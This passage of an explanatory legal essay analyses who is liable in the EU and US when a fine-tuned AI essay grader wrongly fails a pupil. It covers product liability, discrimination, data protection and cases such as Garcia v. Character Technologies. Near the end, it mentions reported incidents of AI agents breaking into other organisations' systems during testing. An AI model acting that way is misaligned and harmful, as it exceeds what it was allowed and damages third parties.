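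Williams and colleagues compare three broader options. Lawmakers could regulate the downstream firms that modify models, require the original providers to reduce the risks of modification, or pass no new rules and rely on voluntary guidance and existing liability law. They expect some rules for original providers to be necessary, and would add duties for downstream firms only where those firms could still raise a risk to an unacceptable level.

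Their main concern is dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and their order of priorities makes sense for these. These priorities suit the grader less well. A provider could restrict what data customers may use for fine-tuning, but 100,000 scored school essays would pass any reasonable filter. If the provider instead refused whole categories of customer, schools would lose useful products along with bad ones.

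Williams and colleagues also worry that downstream firms are too numerous and varied for a single set of rules. The Act partly avoids this problem with its list of high-risk uses. A firm that fine-tunes a model to write birthday poems has almost no duties, while one that fine-tunes a model to grade exams has many, even if both used the same model and the same amount of computing. For harms that depend on the setting, the model's use is a better basis for assigning duties than the amount of training. But the grading company still depends on what the model provider will tell it, so pupils would probably benefit most if the law made clear that a provider who supplies a model for a high-risk product cannot opt out of disclosing the model's known faults.

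## Who must compensate the injured person in Europe?

A company that breaks the AI Act may have to pay a fine, but none of that money goes to the pupil. Suppose the pupil deserved a 4, received a 3, lost the place in the advanced course and paid €1,000 for a private course instead. The pupil would have to rely on other laws to get the €1,000 back. The newest of these, which covers defective products, probably won't help.

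### Software as a product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but does not have to show that anyone was careless.

Software now clearly counts as a product, whether it is installed on a school's computers or runs in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Article 8 therefore makes the fine-tuning company liable for a defective grader. It also makes the model provider liable if the base model is defective, because the provider manufactured that component. The fine-tuning company is still liable for defects in the components it builds in, so it can't avoid compensating an injured person by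 blaming the base model. The school district is not liable under the directive because it only uses the grader.

The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a university group gave the base model away, an injured person could claim only from the company that built it into a product. The directive is less clear about a business that gives a model away to attract customers for its paid services, because it includes only a few examples of when free supply counts as commercial.

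Article 8 also treats anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market or into service, as a manufacturer. Article 4(18) relies first on product safety rules to define "substantial". If those rules set no threshold, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee, and also makes the product more hazardous or hazardous in a new way.

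Hacker and Holweg argue that the AI Act's definition should apply here, so that anyone who becomes a new provider under the Act by modifying an AI system or model also becomes a new manufacturer. Their interpretation would spare firms from applying two different tests. It makes little difference to the grading company, which is the manufacturer of the grader however little it changed the model. It matters more for a firm that buys the finished grader, retrains it for another exam and resells it.

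Under Article 4(5), the original manufacturer's "control" includes modifications by others that the manufacturer authorises or consents to. A provider that sells fine-tuning as a service has arguably consented to the modifications its customers make. It might then be unable to argue that the defect arose only after it supplied the model, because Article 11 removes that defence for substantial modifications within the manufacturer's control. A licence that lets people modify a downloaded model raises the same question.

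Article 11 offers other defences. A manufacturer can prove that even the most advanced knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. The maker of a component can prove that the defect came from the design of the whole product or from the product manufacturer's instructions. A modifier can prove that the defect is in a part that the modification did not affect. This last defence suits someone who replaces a car's brakes, but it fits fine-tuning badly, because a model has no unaffected part if training adjusted all 70 billion parameters.

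The claimant normally has to prove the defect and the causal link, but Articles 9 and 10 make this easier. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. It must presume a defect if the company refuses, or if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, without explaining how the AI works. The claimant still bears part of the burden of proof, and the directive aims to avoid reversing that burden, according to its preamble. Hacker and Holweg therefore go too far in calling these changes a far-reaching reversal.

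### Why a wrong grade usually falls outside

Article 6 allows compensation only for death, personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Personal injury includes medically recognised damage to psychological health. According to the preamble, purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. The €1,000 for the private course is a purely financial loss, so the pupil can't recover it under the directive.

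Oddly, this means the pupil might have a claim for the cost of restoring a novel they had uploaded if a faulty update to the grader deleted the only copy, but would usually have no claim if the grader wrongly failed them.

A pupil who became seriously depressed after the result might have a claim. The directive's preamble requires a medically certified condition that affects the person's general state of health and could need treatment, so disappointment would not be enough. Michot and Kristensen (2026) point out in *The New EU Product Liability Reform* that it is still unclear which conditions will qualify and what medical evidence courts will want.

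Even a pupil with a diagnosis would have to show that the grader was defective. Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. A court might decide that marking essays half a point too low makes the grader a poor product but not an unsafe one. The pupil could reply that distress is a foreseeable result of wrongly failing children, and that a product for schools should be designed with that in mind.

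Where people live may also matter at first, because member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Germany, Finland, Slovakia and Lithuania were among those with draft bills by June 2026, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Austria's justice ministry published its draft only on 23 October and took comments until 12 November, and Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) lists no government bill after that. A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so people in a country that misses the deadline may temporarily have to rely on older national rules. Courts must still interpret those rules in line with the directive as far as they can.

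The old rules still apply to products already on the market. But Jones Day notes that a substantial modification after the deadline can bring an older product under the new directive. This could happen to an essay grader if its maker replaced the base model.

### Sharing the loss

Suppose a court accepts that the grader's defect caused a pupil's depression, that treatment cost €6,000, and that the base model and the fine-tuning both contributed. Under Article 12 the two companies are jointly and severally liable, so the pupil can claim the whole €6,000 from either. If the fine-tuning company pays, Article 14 lets it claim part of the money back from the provider (a right of recourse). It might recover €3,000 if the loss is divided by the equal causal shares calculated earlier for the dialect gap, but national law determines the division.

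If either the provider or the fine-tuning company is bankrupt, the pupil can still claim the full €6,000 from the other company, which then bears the whole loss. Neither company can use a contract to limit what it owes the pupil. Nor can it pay less because someone else, such as a teacher who confirmed the score without reading the essay, also contributed to the harm.

Hacker and Holweg propose dividing liability by causation, using the comparative tests described earlier to decide who is liable. The directive itself establishes joint and several liability and recourse, but not these tests.

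Part of that proposal conflicts with the directive. Hacker and Holweg would place liability on the provider if the fault comes entirely from the original model. But Article 8 makes a manufacturer liable for defective components it built into its product, so the pupil could still claim full compensation from the grading company. Hacker and Holweg's test would be more useful when the company later sought recourse from the provider. It could also protect a firm that is liable only as a modifier, since such a firm can avoid liability by showing that the defect is unrelated to its modification.

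### The pupil's other routes

The directive leaves other claims intact, and three of them might cover the €1,000.

| Claim | Whom the pupil can sue | What the pupil must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Fault under national law | The district, the company or the provider | A breach of duty, a loss of a kind the law covers, and a causal link |
| Discrimination | The district, and perhaps the companies | Facts suggesting that the grader disadvantages an ethnic group; the defendant must then disprove or justify this |
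| Data protection | The district, and the company if it broke its own duties | A breach, a loss and a causal link; the defendant must then prove that it was not responsible |

National laws on fault-based liability generally require people to take reasonable care not to harm others. Hacker and Holweg expect courts to ask what each party in the chain could reasonably have done, given its control over the system. The pupil might argue that the provider hid a known weakness with dialect, that the company never tested for one, or that the district gave teachers only 48 seconds to review each essay. In Germany, a claim over a mistake made on official duty at a state school is normally against the public authority, not the teacher.

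Complaints can strengthen such a claim. In 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that Google had to act once it learned that its search box was suggesting defamatory terms. In a related dispute, the box had suggested "prostitute" after the name of the then German president's wife. Hacker and Holweg think the same principle applies to firms that fine-tune language models. If so, the claim would be stronger against a grading company that had ignored a district's reports about dialect than against one that had received none.

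The pupil still has to prove fault, which Hacker and Holweg consider very hard and sometimes impossible for an individual facing a complex chain of companies. If the loss is only financial, the pupil would also need a basis other than the general rule in German law, which protects interests such as health, freedom and property, but not money alone. One such basis is the breach of a law that protects individuals, and Hacker and Holweg believe that the AI Act is clearly such a law. Even if courts agree, the Act's duties for exam graders do not begin until December 2027, so a pupil who loses a place before then can't rely on them.

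**Discrimination.** The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 bans discrimination based on racial or ethnic origin in education, among other areas. It covers indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage without a good enough justification. The pupil does not have to prove intent. In the earlier example, one in four dialect speakers at the pass mark wrongly failed, compared with one in 36 other pupils. Figures like these could be enough to make the district justify its use of the grader, but the pupil doesn't have the district's figures.

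A dialect is not the same as an ethnic origin. In a 2015 case about electricity meters in a Roma district of a Bulgarian town, the EU's Court of Justice listed language among the marks of an ethnic group. In 2017 it added that a single criterion can't establish someone's ethnic origin. A pupil whose way of writing is typical of an ethnic minority therefore has a much better case than one who writes in a regional dialect such as Bavarian. A pupil who received a wrong score because of a random error has no case.

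The district is the obvious defendant because it provides the education. According to Hacker and Holweg, anyone who made a significant causal contribution to discrimination is jointly and severally liable, regardless of fault. On this view, the pupil could also sue both companies, though a court might hesitate to hold a model provider liable when it has no relationship with the pupil.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, such as when national law authorises these decisions and includes suitable safeguards. The GDPR applies to exams because the Court of Justice decided in the 2017 Nowak case that a candidate's answers and the examiner's comments are personal data.

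The district will probably say that a teacher made the decision. A similar argument failed in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, which argued that it only supplied a score and the bank made the decision. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

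If teachers confirm nearly every score without reading the essay, the grader's score of 3 may be the decision in the same sense. A log in which a teacher confirmed thirty scores in one minute could be evidence of this. But SCHUFA decided for itself how to use people's data, whereas a grading company normally processes essays on the district's instructions, so the district would still be the main defendant.

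A later ruling may help the pupil find out what happened. In February 2025, the court ruled in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system had actually used her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests.

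The GDPR allows compensation for both financial loss and distress. In a 2023 case about Austria's postal service, the Court of Justice held that the claimant must prove actual damage, not just a breach, though the damage need not be serious. If the district and the company are both responsible for the damage, each is liable for all of it, and whichever pays can then claim back the other's share. A provider whose model the company downloaded will normally fall outside this claim because it never handles the pupil's data, but a provider that runs the grader on its own servers may fall within it.

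This is probably the pupil's best way to recover the €1,000 if the teacher's review was a formality. But the breach is the unlawful automated decision, not the wrong score, so the pupil must also show that a proper review would have produced a 4. If a teacher carefully read the essay and agreed with the 3, the claim fails, even if the score was unfair.

### Google's AI Overviews in Munich

In 2026, a German court took a strict view of companies that present AI output to the public. Two related publishing businesses had complained about AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results. When someone searched for one of the businesses with the German word for "scam", which Google's search box suggested, the summary began with "Yes" and described dubious business practices. The summary had mixed up the publishers with other companies.

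On 28 May 2026 the Munich regional court ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. According to LG München I (2026), the summaries were Google's own content, not a list of other people's. They combined material from several websites into new claims, and none of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other companies. Google argued that users could check the links. The court replied that whoever makes a statement is not excused because others can check it, and that the summaries would be much less useful if people had to check every source.

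Schneier (2026) supports this approach in *AI and Liability*. He argues that a company that hired people to write summaries would be liable for their mistakes, so exempting it when it uses AI would reward it for replacing them.

The judgment is of limited help to the pupil. It is an interim order to stop, for which German law does not require fault, and it awards no damages. It also concerns false statements of fact, whereas a score is mostly an evaluation. The judgment would be more relevant if the grader had falsely stated that the pupil copied the essay. It may be overturned, since Google told Xpert.Digital (2026) in June that it intended to appeal.

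The judgment also doesn't settle who is responsible when several companies are involved, because the case had no outside model supplier. The court held Google responsible because Google had introduced the AI and offered it to users, and because it alone could influence how the AI worked. With the essay grader, these reasons apply to different parties. The district introduces the grader and shows its comments to pupils but can't change how it works. The fine-tuning company can change it, and so can the provider if the model runs on the provider's servers. The fine-tuning company seems the most exposed, but a court could also read the judgment as supporting a claim against the district or the provider.

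### The withdrawn directive and the dispute over reviving it

In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant showed that a company had breached a relevant duty of care, a court could in some circumstances have presumed that the breach caused the AI's output. For example, a pupil who proved that the company had unlawfully skipped testing the AI might not have had to prove that this led to the score of 3, but would still have had to show that the score caused the loss.

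The Commission withdrew the proposed directive in 2025, as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive. Commission members debated the decision with the European Parliament on 22 October 2026. Commissioner Jozef Síkela told Parliament that the Commission had supported the directive but national governments were very reluctant (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). He added that the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive already cover some aspects of liability.

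Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want liability rules back. Brando Benifei, a Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, argues that fines punish companies without compensating victims, who still struggle to prove fault and causation. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared AI companies to a phone charger maker, which would have to pay for the damage if its charger exploded.

On the other side, Arba Kokalari of the centre-right said that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act and warned that European developers are falling behind American and Chinese competitors (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). But the centre-right is divided. Axel Voss, a German conservative, proposed an international inspection system that would include liability requirements.

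Benifei has the better argument about the AI Act, which might give the pupil an explanation but not €1,000. Van Sparrentak's comparison is weaker, because the new Product Liability Directive already treats software like a charger if it injures someone or damages their home. The directive does not cover harms such as a lost school place, so the pupil has to use other laws and, in a claim based on fault, prove that someone was careless.

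Much of the current pressure for a new law comes from incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during testing, and van Sparrentak wants the law to cover testing and development. The Product Liability Directive probably would not cover such incidents, because it applies only to products that someone has put on the market or into service. A new law written mainly for escaped agents might do little to help a pupil. The 2022 proposal would have helped more, but it would not have removed the need to prove fault or changed which kinds of loss national law covers.

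## Who can be sued in the United States?

A pupil in the United States who loses the same place and pays $1,000 for a private course would have to rely mostly on tort law, the rules on compensating people for wrongs, and couldn't use European liability or data protection law. State judges developed tort law case by case and state legislatures have changed parts of it, so the answer can vary by state. The table shows how five doctrines might apply to the parties behind the essay grader.

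| Doctrine | What a court asks | Model provider | Fine-tuning company | School district |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Did the defendant fail to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm? | Perhaps, if it knew its model underrated a dialect and kept quiet | Perhaps, if it never tested for a dialect gap | Perhaps, if it ignored complaints, but it may be immune |
| Defective product | Did the defendant sell a product that was unreasonably dangerous? | Only as the maker of a component | The most likely defendant | No, because it only uses the grader |
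| Component parts | Was the part itself defective, or did its maker help build it into the product? | The most likely defendant | Still answers for the whole grader | No |
| Substantial alteration | Did a later change to the product cause the harm? | Can use this as a defence | Answers for its own changes | Answers for changes it makes, such as new cut-points |
| Agency | Did one party act on another's behalf and under its control? | Rarely an agent | Possibly the district's agent | Answers for its teachers' work, unless immune |

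### Carelessness and defective products

A negligence case about the grader would depend largely on what each party could have foreseen. A company that sells exam graders could hardly deny that a faulty one might fail pupils who deserved to pass. Courts generally ask whether a defendant could have foreseen that kind of harm, not whether it knew the victim, so the provider might not be protected by never having heard of the grader. If the provider had published a test in which its model read a dialect badly, it would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

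VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, expect plaintiffs to use AI companies' public warnings against them, and company lawyers to respond by pushing for less candour. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* makes a similar point about the insurer Nippon Life's lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI publishes "system cards" that describe its models' safety measures and remaining risks, and a plaintiff can cite them as evidence of what the company knew. If providers publish less, firms such as the grading company will lose information they need. But providers that stay silent also risk liability, because failing to warn customers about a known weakness can be negligent.

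Strict product liability doesn't require carelessness, but to prove that the grader's design was defective, the pupil in many states has to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. The earlier experiment with four graders could help the pupil show this, since replacing either the company's essays or the base model removed most of the dialect gap. The company chose both, so it could have replaced either one if it could afford to.

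The bigger obstacle is the type of loss, because product liability, as in Europe, mainly covers injury and property damage, not a lost school place. Courts also often reject negligence claims for purely financial loss when the parties had no contract.

Companies that mark exams have paid settlements for their mistakes. In 2000, a contractor used a faulty answer key for a Minnesota mathematics test and wrongly failed about 8,000 pupils. A father discovered the error when he asked to see his daughter's paper, and the contractor later settled for up to $12 million. In 2006, the Educational Testing Service agreed to pay $11.1 million, or about $2,700 per person before lawyers' fees, after its graders marked short written answers on a test for teachers too harshly and wrongly failed about 4,100 people.

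Neither case involved AI, and a settlement sets no precedent because no court decides who was right. But both suggest that a fault affecting thousands of pupils can be worth a lawsuit, even though few lawyers would take on one pupil's claim for $1,000.

### Google as an alleged supplier to Character.AI

The ruling closest to the model provider's situation is probably *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Character.AI is an app for chatting with invented characters. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024 after months of intense conversations on it. She sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, where the founders had earlier worked on a language model called LaMDA.

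Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. Garcia replied that Google was liable as the maker of a component. The court explained that Florida law allows a component maker to be held liable in two situations: when the component itself is defective and causes the harm, or when the maker took a substantial part in integrating it into the product, in a way that made the product defective and caused the harm.

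Garcia alleged that the Character.AI app's model was invented and first built at Google, that Google contributed intellectual property, and that the product could not have existed without the specialised chips in Google's cloud service. The court held that these allegations, if true, could make Google liable. Google would not have supplied a component if Character.AI had only used technology similar to LaMDA's that Google had made public.

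The point about public technology should give little reassurance to a provider that publishes a model's weights. Other firms can use a published research method to build their own models, but downloaded weights become part of the customer's product, so they look much more like a component.

The court contrasted Google's alleged role with that of a car-seat maker in an earlier case. The seat maker had designed its seats with the car company, but this did not count as substantially participating in integrating them into the car. A provider that runs the same automated fine-tuning service for every customer seems closer to the seat maker. If its engineers helped design the grader, its role would be closer to Google's alleged role in Garcia.

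Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting Character.AI. That claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it, so routine business services are not enough. The court let the claim proceed because Garcia cited internal Google reports about the dangers of LaMDA and alleged that Google had tailored its services to Character.AI's needs.

The court treated the app as a product only for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, and not for claims about the ideas it expressed. A claim over an essay score could be either kind. The pupil would argue that it concerns the design of the scoring method, while the company would argue that the score is an opinion about an essay.

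The court was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so it had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* therefore overstates the ruling's importance when it calls it a "complete game-changer". In July 2025 the court refused to certify an early appeal, according to the National Law Review. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). Google and Character.AI reportedly agreed in principle to settle several such suits (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). The Garcia settlement left open whether Google was liable.

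Character.AI entered bankruptcy in October 2026, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. A plaintiff suing a bankrupt company has good reason to sue its wealthy supplier too, but how much this helps depends on the state. Florida has largely abolished joint and several liability for negligence, so each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault. If a jury there assigned 70% of the fault for a $1 million loss to a bankrupt company and 30% to its supplier, the plaintiff might recover only $300,000. California still lets the plaintiff collect all economic losses, such as medical bills, from either defendant.

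### When a later company changes the model

A provider can also argue that the fine-tuning company changed its product. Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of tort law that many state courts follow, makes a seller liable only if the product reaches the user without substantial change.

New York's highest court applied this idea strictly in 1980. A factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastics-moulding machine, and a worker injured his hand. The court held that the machine's maker was not liable for a defective design, even if it could have foreseen the change. In a 1998 case about a meat grinder without its safety guard, the same court held that a manufacturer may still have to warn users about the dangers of foreseeable modifications. Some other states go further and hold manufacturers liable for harm from changes they could have foreseen.

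Peter Henderson wrote in Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023) that a model's creator could claim that fine-tuning had broken the causal link to the harm. This defence works best when a customer deliberately removed the model's safeguards. It is less convincing for the grader if the provider sold fine-tuning as a service, because the provider then expected customers to change the model. The provider also could not blame fine-tuning for the dialect gap if comparative tests found the same gap in the original model.

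No US court appears to have decided how a model provider and an independent company that fine-tuned its model should share liability. A 2026 ruling involving Snap, which launched a chatbot called My AI using OpenAI's technology, did not settle the question. Utah sued Snap in June 2025 over the design of Snapchat, including claims about My AI, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah Sues Snapchat For Unleashing Experimental AI Technology On Young Users* (2025). Snap then challenged Utah in federal court. In March 2026 the judge declined to interfere with the state's case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Utah Wins Dismissal of Snapchat Suit Over Age-Check Enforcement* (2026). The decision was about which court should act, not about the chatbot.

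### Workday as an employer's agent

Workday sells software that helps employers sort job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through it without success, and sued Workday instead of the employers. Federal employment discrimination laws mostly bind employers, but they also cover an employer's agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let Mobley's case proceed on the theory that employers had delegated part of their traditional role, rejecting candidates, to Workday.

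Judge Lin refused to dismiss further claims in 2026 (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, June 2026). Workday had also argued that California's civil rights law did not apply, although the company is based in California. According to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*, the judge called this position "odd" and suggested it would expose Workday to the laws of all 50 states.

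In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for people to bring an age discrimination claim together, and more than 15,000 have joined. Workday asked her on 10 November 2026 to break up this group and refuse permission for wider class actions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found Workday liable for discrimination.

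Workday says that it made none of the hiring decisions, that each employer chose which features to switch on, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000 people. A pupil who doesn't know whether software marked an essay would also have trouble proving that it did.

Workday also notes that applicants reported rejection or silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Most job applications fail anyway, so this doesn't show that the features had no effect. A better test would compare rejection rates for similar applicants with and without the features.

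Under Lin's reasoning, a grading company might be the district's agent if its software in effect decided who failed and teachers confirmed the scores without reading them. But her ruling depends on the wording of employment law. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on race discrimination in schools, applies to bodies that receive federal money and does not mention agents. The model provider is even less likely to be the district's agent, since the district did not delegate anything to it.

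### What a pupil can claim from a public school

Title VI bans discrimination based on race, colour or national origin, and covers nearly every public school district. A pupil can sue a district for intentional discrimination. But nobody intended the dialect gap, and continuing to use the grader after learning about the gap might not prove intent, since courts generally ask whether officials acted because of the effect on a group, not merely despite it.

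A disparate-impact claim, like a European claim of indirect discrimination, is based on a practice's unequal effects and does not require proof of intent. If most of the dialect speakers in the earlier example were Black, the much higher rate at which they were wrongly failed would be strong initial evidence for such a claim.

The Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that individuals can't bring disparate-impact claims under Title VI. That left enforcement to federal agencies, which are now retreating from it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered them to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, and in December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its Title VI rules on the subject. Supporters of this policy argue that such rules push institutions to make decisions by race to avoid unequal results. Critics reply that discrimination is often hidden or unintended, so victims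 can rarely prove intent. The critics' point seems especially strong for software, which can treat groups differently without anyone intending it.

Job applicants are better off than pupils, because individuals can still bring disparate-impact claims under federal employment law. Pupils have to rely on other laws. California and Illinois let individuals sue over the discriminatory effects of certain public programmes, and the federal Equal Educational Opportunities Act of 1974 requires schools to take "appropriate action" to overcome language barriers.

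In 1979 a federal judge in Michigan applied that act to a dialect. Black children in Ann Arbor had sued their school district, and the judge found that it had failed to help teachers take account of the children's home dialect when teaching them to read. The judge ordered the district to produce a plan for doing so. This may be the most useful precedent for a pupil whose dialect a grader underrates, but it comes from one trial court, and the remedy was help for teachers rather than money.

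Getting $1,000 from a public school through tort law would be harder. Government bodies are generally immune from tort claims unless the state allows them. Texas lifts this immunity for school districts only in accidents involving motor vehicles, so a claim over a badly chosen essay grader would be blocked. Other states protect policy decisions, which might include buying a grader, or require people to give notice of a claim within a few months. State immunity does not block Title VI claims, but these usually require proof of intentional discrimination.

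Courts are also reluctant to treat careless teaching or assessment as a legal wrong. In a New York case, a boy scored 74 on an intelligence test, one point below the cut-off, and went into classes for children with intellectual disabilities. A psychologist had recommended testing him again within two years, but the school board never did. A jury awarded him $750,000. In 1979 the state's highest court rejected the claim because it did not want judges to second-guess schools' professional decisions.

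The companies usually don't share the district's immunity. A pupil's lawyer may therefore prefer to sue the grading company, even if the district's choice of pass mark or its hurried reviews did more to cause the harm.

### Section 230 and generated text

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. For example, a student normally can't sue a social network over a classmate's insulting post. As Morrison Foerster (2026) explains, the question for generative AI is whether a model's output is information from "another" provider or the company's own speech.

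The law professor Chinmayi Sharma told Fortune (2025) that companies often keep their Section 230 immunity when AI only extracts quotations or snippets, as a search engine does. A chatbot that writes new text looks more like an author. Similarly, the pupil supplied the essay, but the grader produced the score the pupil is complaining about. Section 230 would therefore probably not protect either company.

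The Supreme Court has not settled the question, and some cases are closer. According to Crowell & Moring, a federal court in California considered Meta's use of generative AI to improve advertisements in two cases, the second in March 2026. The court treated whether Meta had contributed enough to lose Section 230 protection as a question of fact. Courts are growing more reluctant to apply Section 230 at the start of a case, according to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026). A company may therefore have to hand over evidence even if it eventually wins.

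Henderson pointed out that the more a developer shapes a model's output to fit its own standards, the weaker its claim that the output is someone else's information. This creates an odd incentive, because a provider that trained its model not to call a dialect "not proper English" would be doing the right thing but could weaken its defence in another case.

Defamation cases give some idea of what happens when a company can't or doesn't rely on immunity. In July 2026 Google failed to end a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). That decision only lets the case continue. OpenAI, by contrast, won a judgment in Georgia in May 2025 in a case where ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. OpenAI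 won partly because ChatGPT had warned that it could make mistakes, the journalist had not believed the claim, and Walters had suffered no loss. A similar warning would help a grading company less if the teacher accepted the score and the pupil lost a place.

### Laws in California, Connecticut and Colorado

Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has prevented defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously. It applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the system, so it covers all three parties in the grader's chain. The law does not make anyone liable by itself. The grading company can still argue that it did not cause the harm, could not have foreseen it, or shares the fault with the provider.

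The argument for the law is that companies should not escape responsibility by giving their products more autonomy. A developer might object that the law encourages people to sue firms that had little control over how others used their models, but defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it. The law's main effect is probably to rule out the bad argument that a product's autonomy excuses the company, before any court accepts it.

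*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that a narrower Connecticut rule, in force since October 2026, stops employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims. The rule applies to the organisation that uses the software, not to its maker. It could help a teacher who applied for a job at a school, but not a pupil.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act required developers of high-risk systems to use "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination (Curl and Rozenshtein, *Mapping AI Policy*, 2026). It also gave duties to organisations that used such systems for important decisions, including those about educational opportunities. Supporters wanted companies to look for bias before it harmed anyone. Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations, partly because it regulated discriminatory results regardless of intent, and the legislature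 delayed it until June 2026.

In May 2026 Colorado replaced the act with a narrower law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law mainly requires developers to give their customers documentation, and organisations that use a system to tell people about it, explain unfavourable decisions and offer human review. The change responds to businesses' complaints about the cost of the original duties, but it leaves the people affected to do more of the work of discovering discrimination. A pupil might learn why one essay failed without learning that the grader underrates a whole dialect. The state's attorney general enforces the law, so the pupil could not use it to sue for the $1,000.

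### Lawsuits or new rules in Washington

The White House would rather rely on lawsuits than on new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be liable for what they build (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Bessent and the former White House adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability laws work better than new rules. The law professor Gabriel Weil warns that an AI agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

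The administration has also proposed, in its policy framework, that states not hold developers liable for other people's unlawful use of their models, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*. This is reasonable if a criminal misuses a sound model. But if a district's use of the grader amounts to unlawful discrimination because of a fault in the base model, a broad exemption could protect the model's provider even though the pupil has a good case against it.

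Several proposals in Congress respond to AI agents that break into computer systems. Stanciuc reports that a bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, would hold a developer liable for failing to reasonably restrict its models' ability to hack. Efforts by other senators would impose civil and criminal liability on users as well as makers, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Supporters say this would give companies a stronger incentive to prevent attacks.

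In the House of Representatives, Lori Trahan's draft bill would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne raises the underlying question of whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability if reasonable care cannot remove the risk. For example, a grader may still make a few mistakes after everyone has tested it properly. But strict liability would also make careful developers pay for harms they could not prevent, and might discourage them from offering useful products.

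Two earlier Senate bills are more relevant to the grader. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced in 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue their developers in federal court. An organisation that substantially modified a system could be liable as if it were the developer. As introduced, the bill also counts financial injury as harm, so the pupil might recover the $1,000 that ordinary product liability excludes. Its sponsors argue that liability would encourage safer design, while opponents of such laws worry about the cost of lawsuits, especially for small firms.

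Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead protect developers from some claims when professionals such as doctors and lawyers rely on their AI, provided that the developers publish how it works and what its limits are. The reasoning is that a trained professional can judge when to trust a tool. It is unclear whether teachers would count as professionals under the bill. If they did, the bill could protect the companies while leaving the teacher to answer for a score they were not given time to check. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

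## Do contracts and liability rules place the burden on whoever can best prevent harm?

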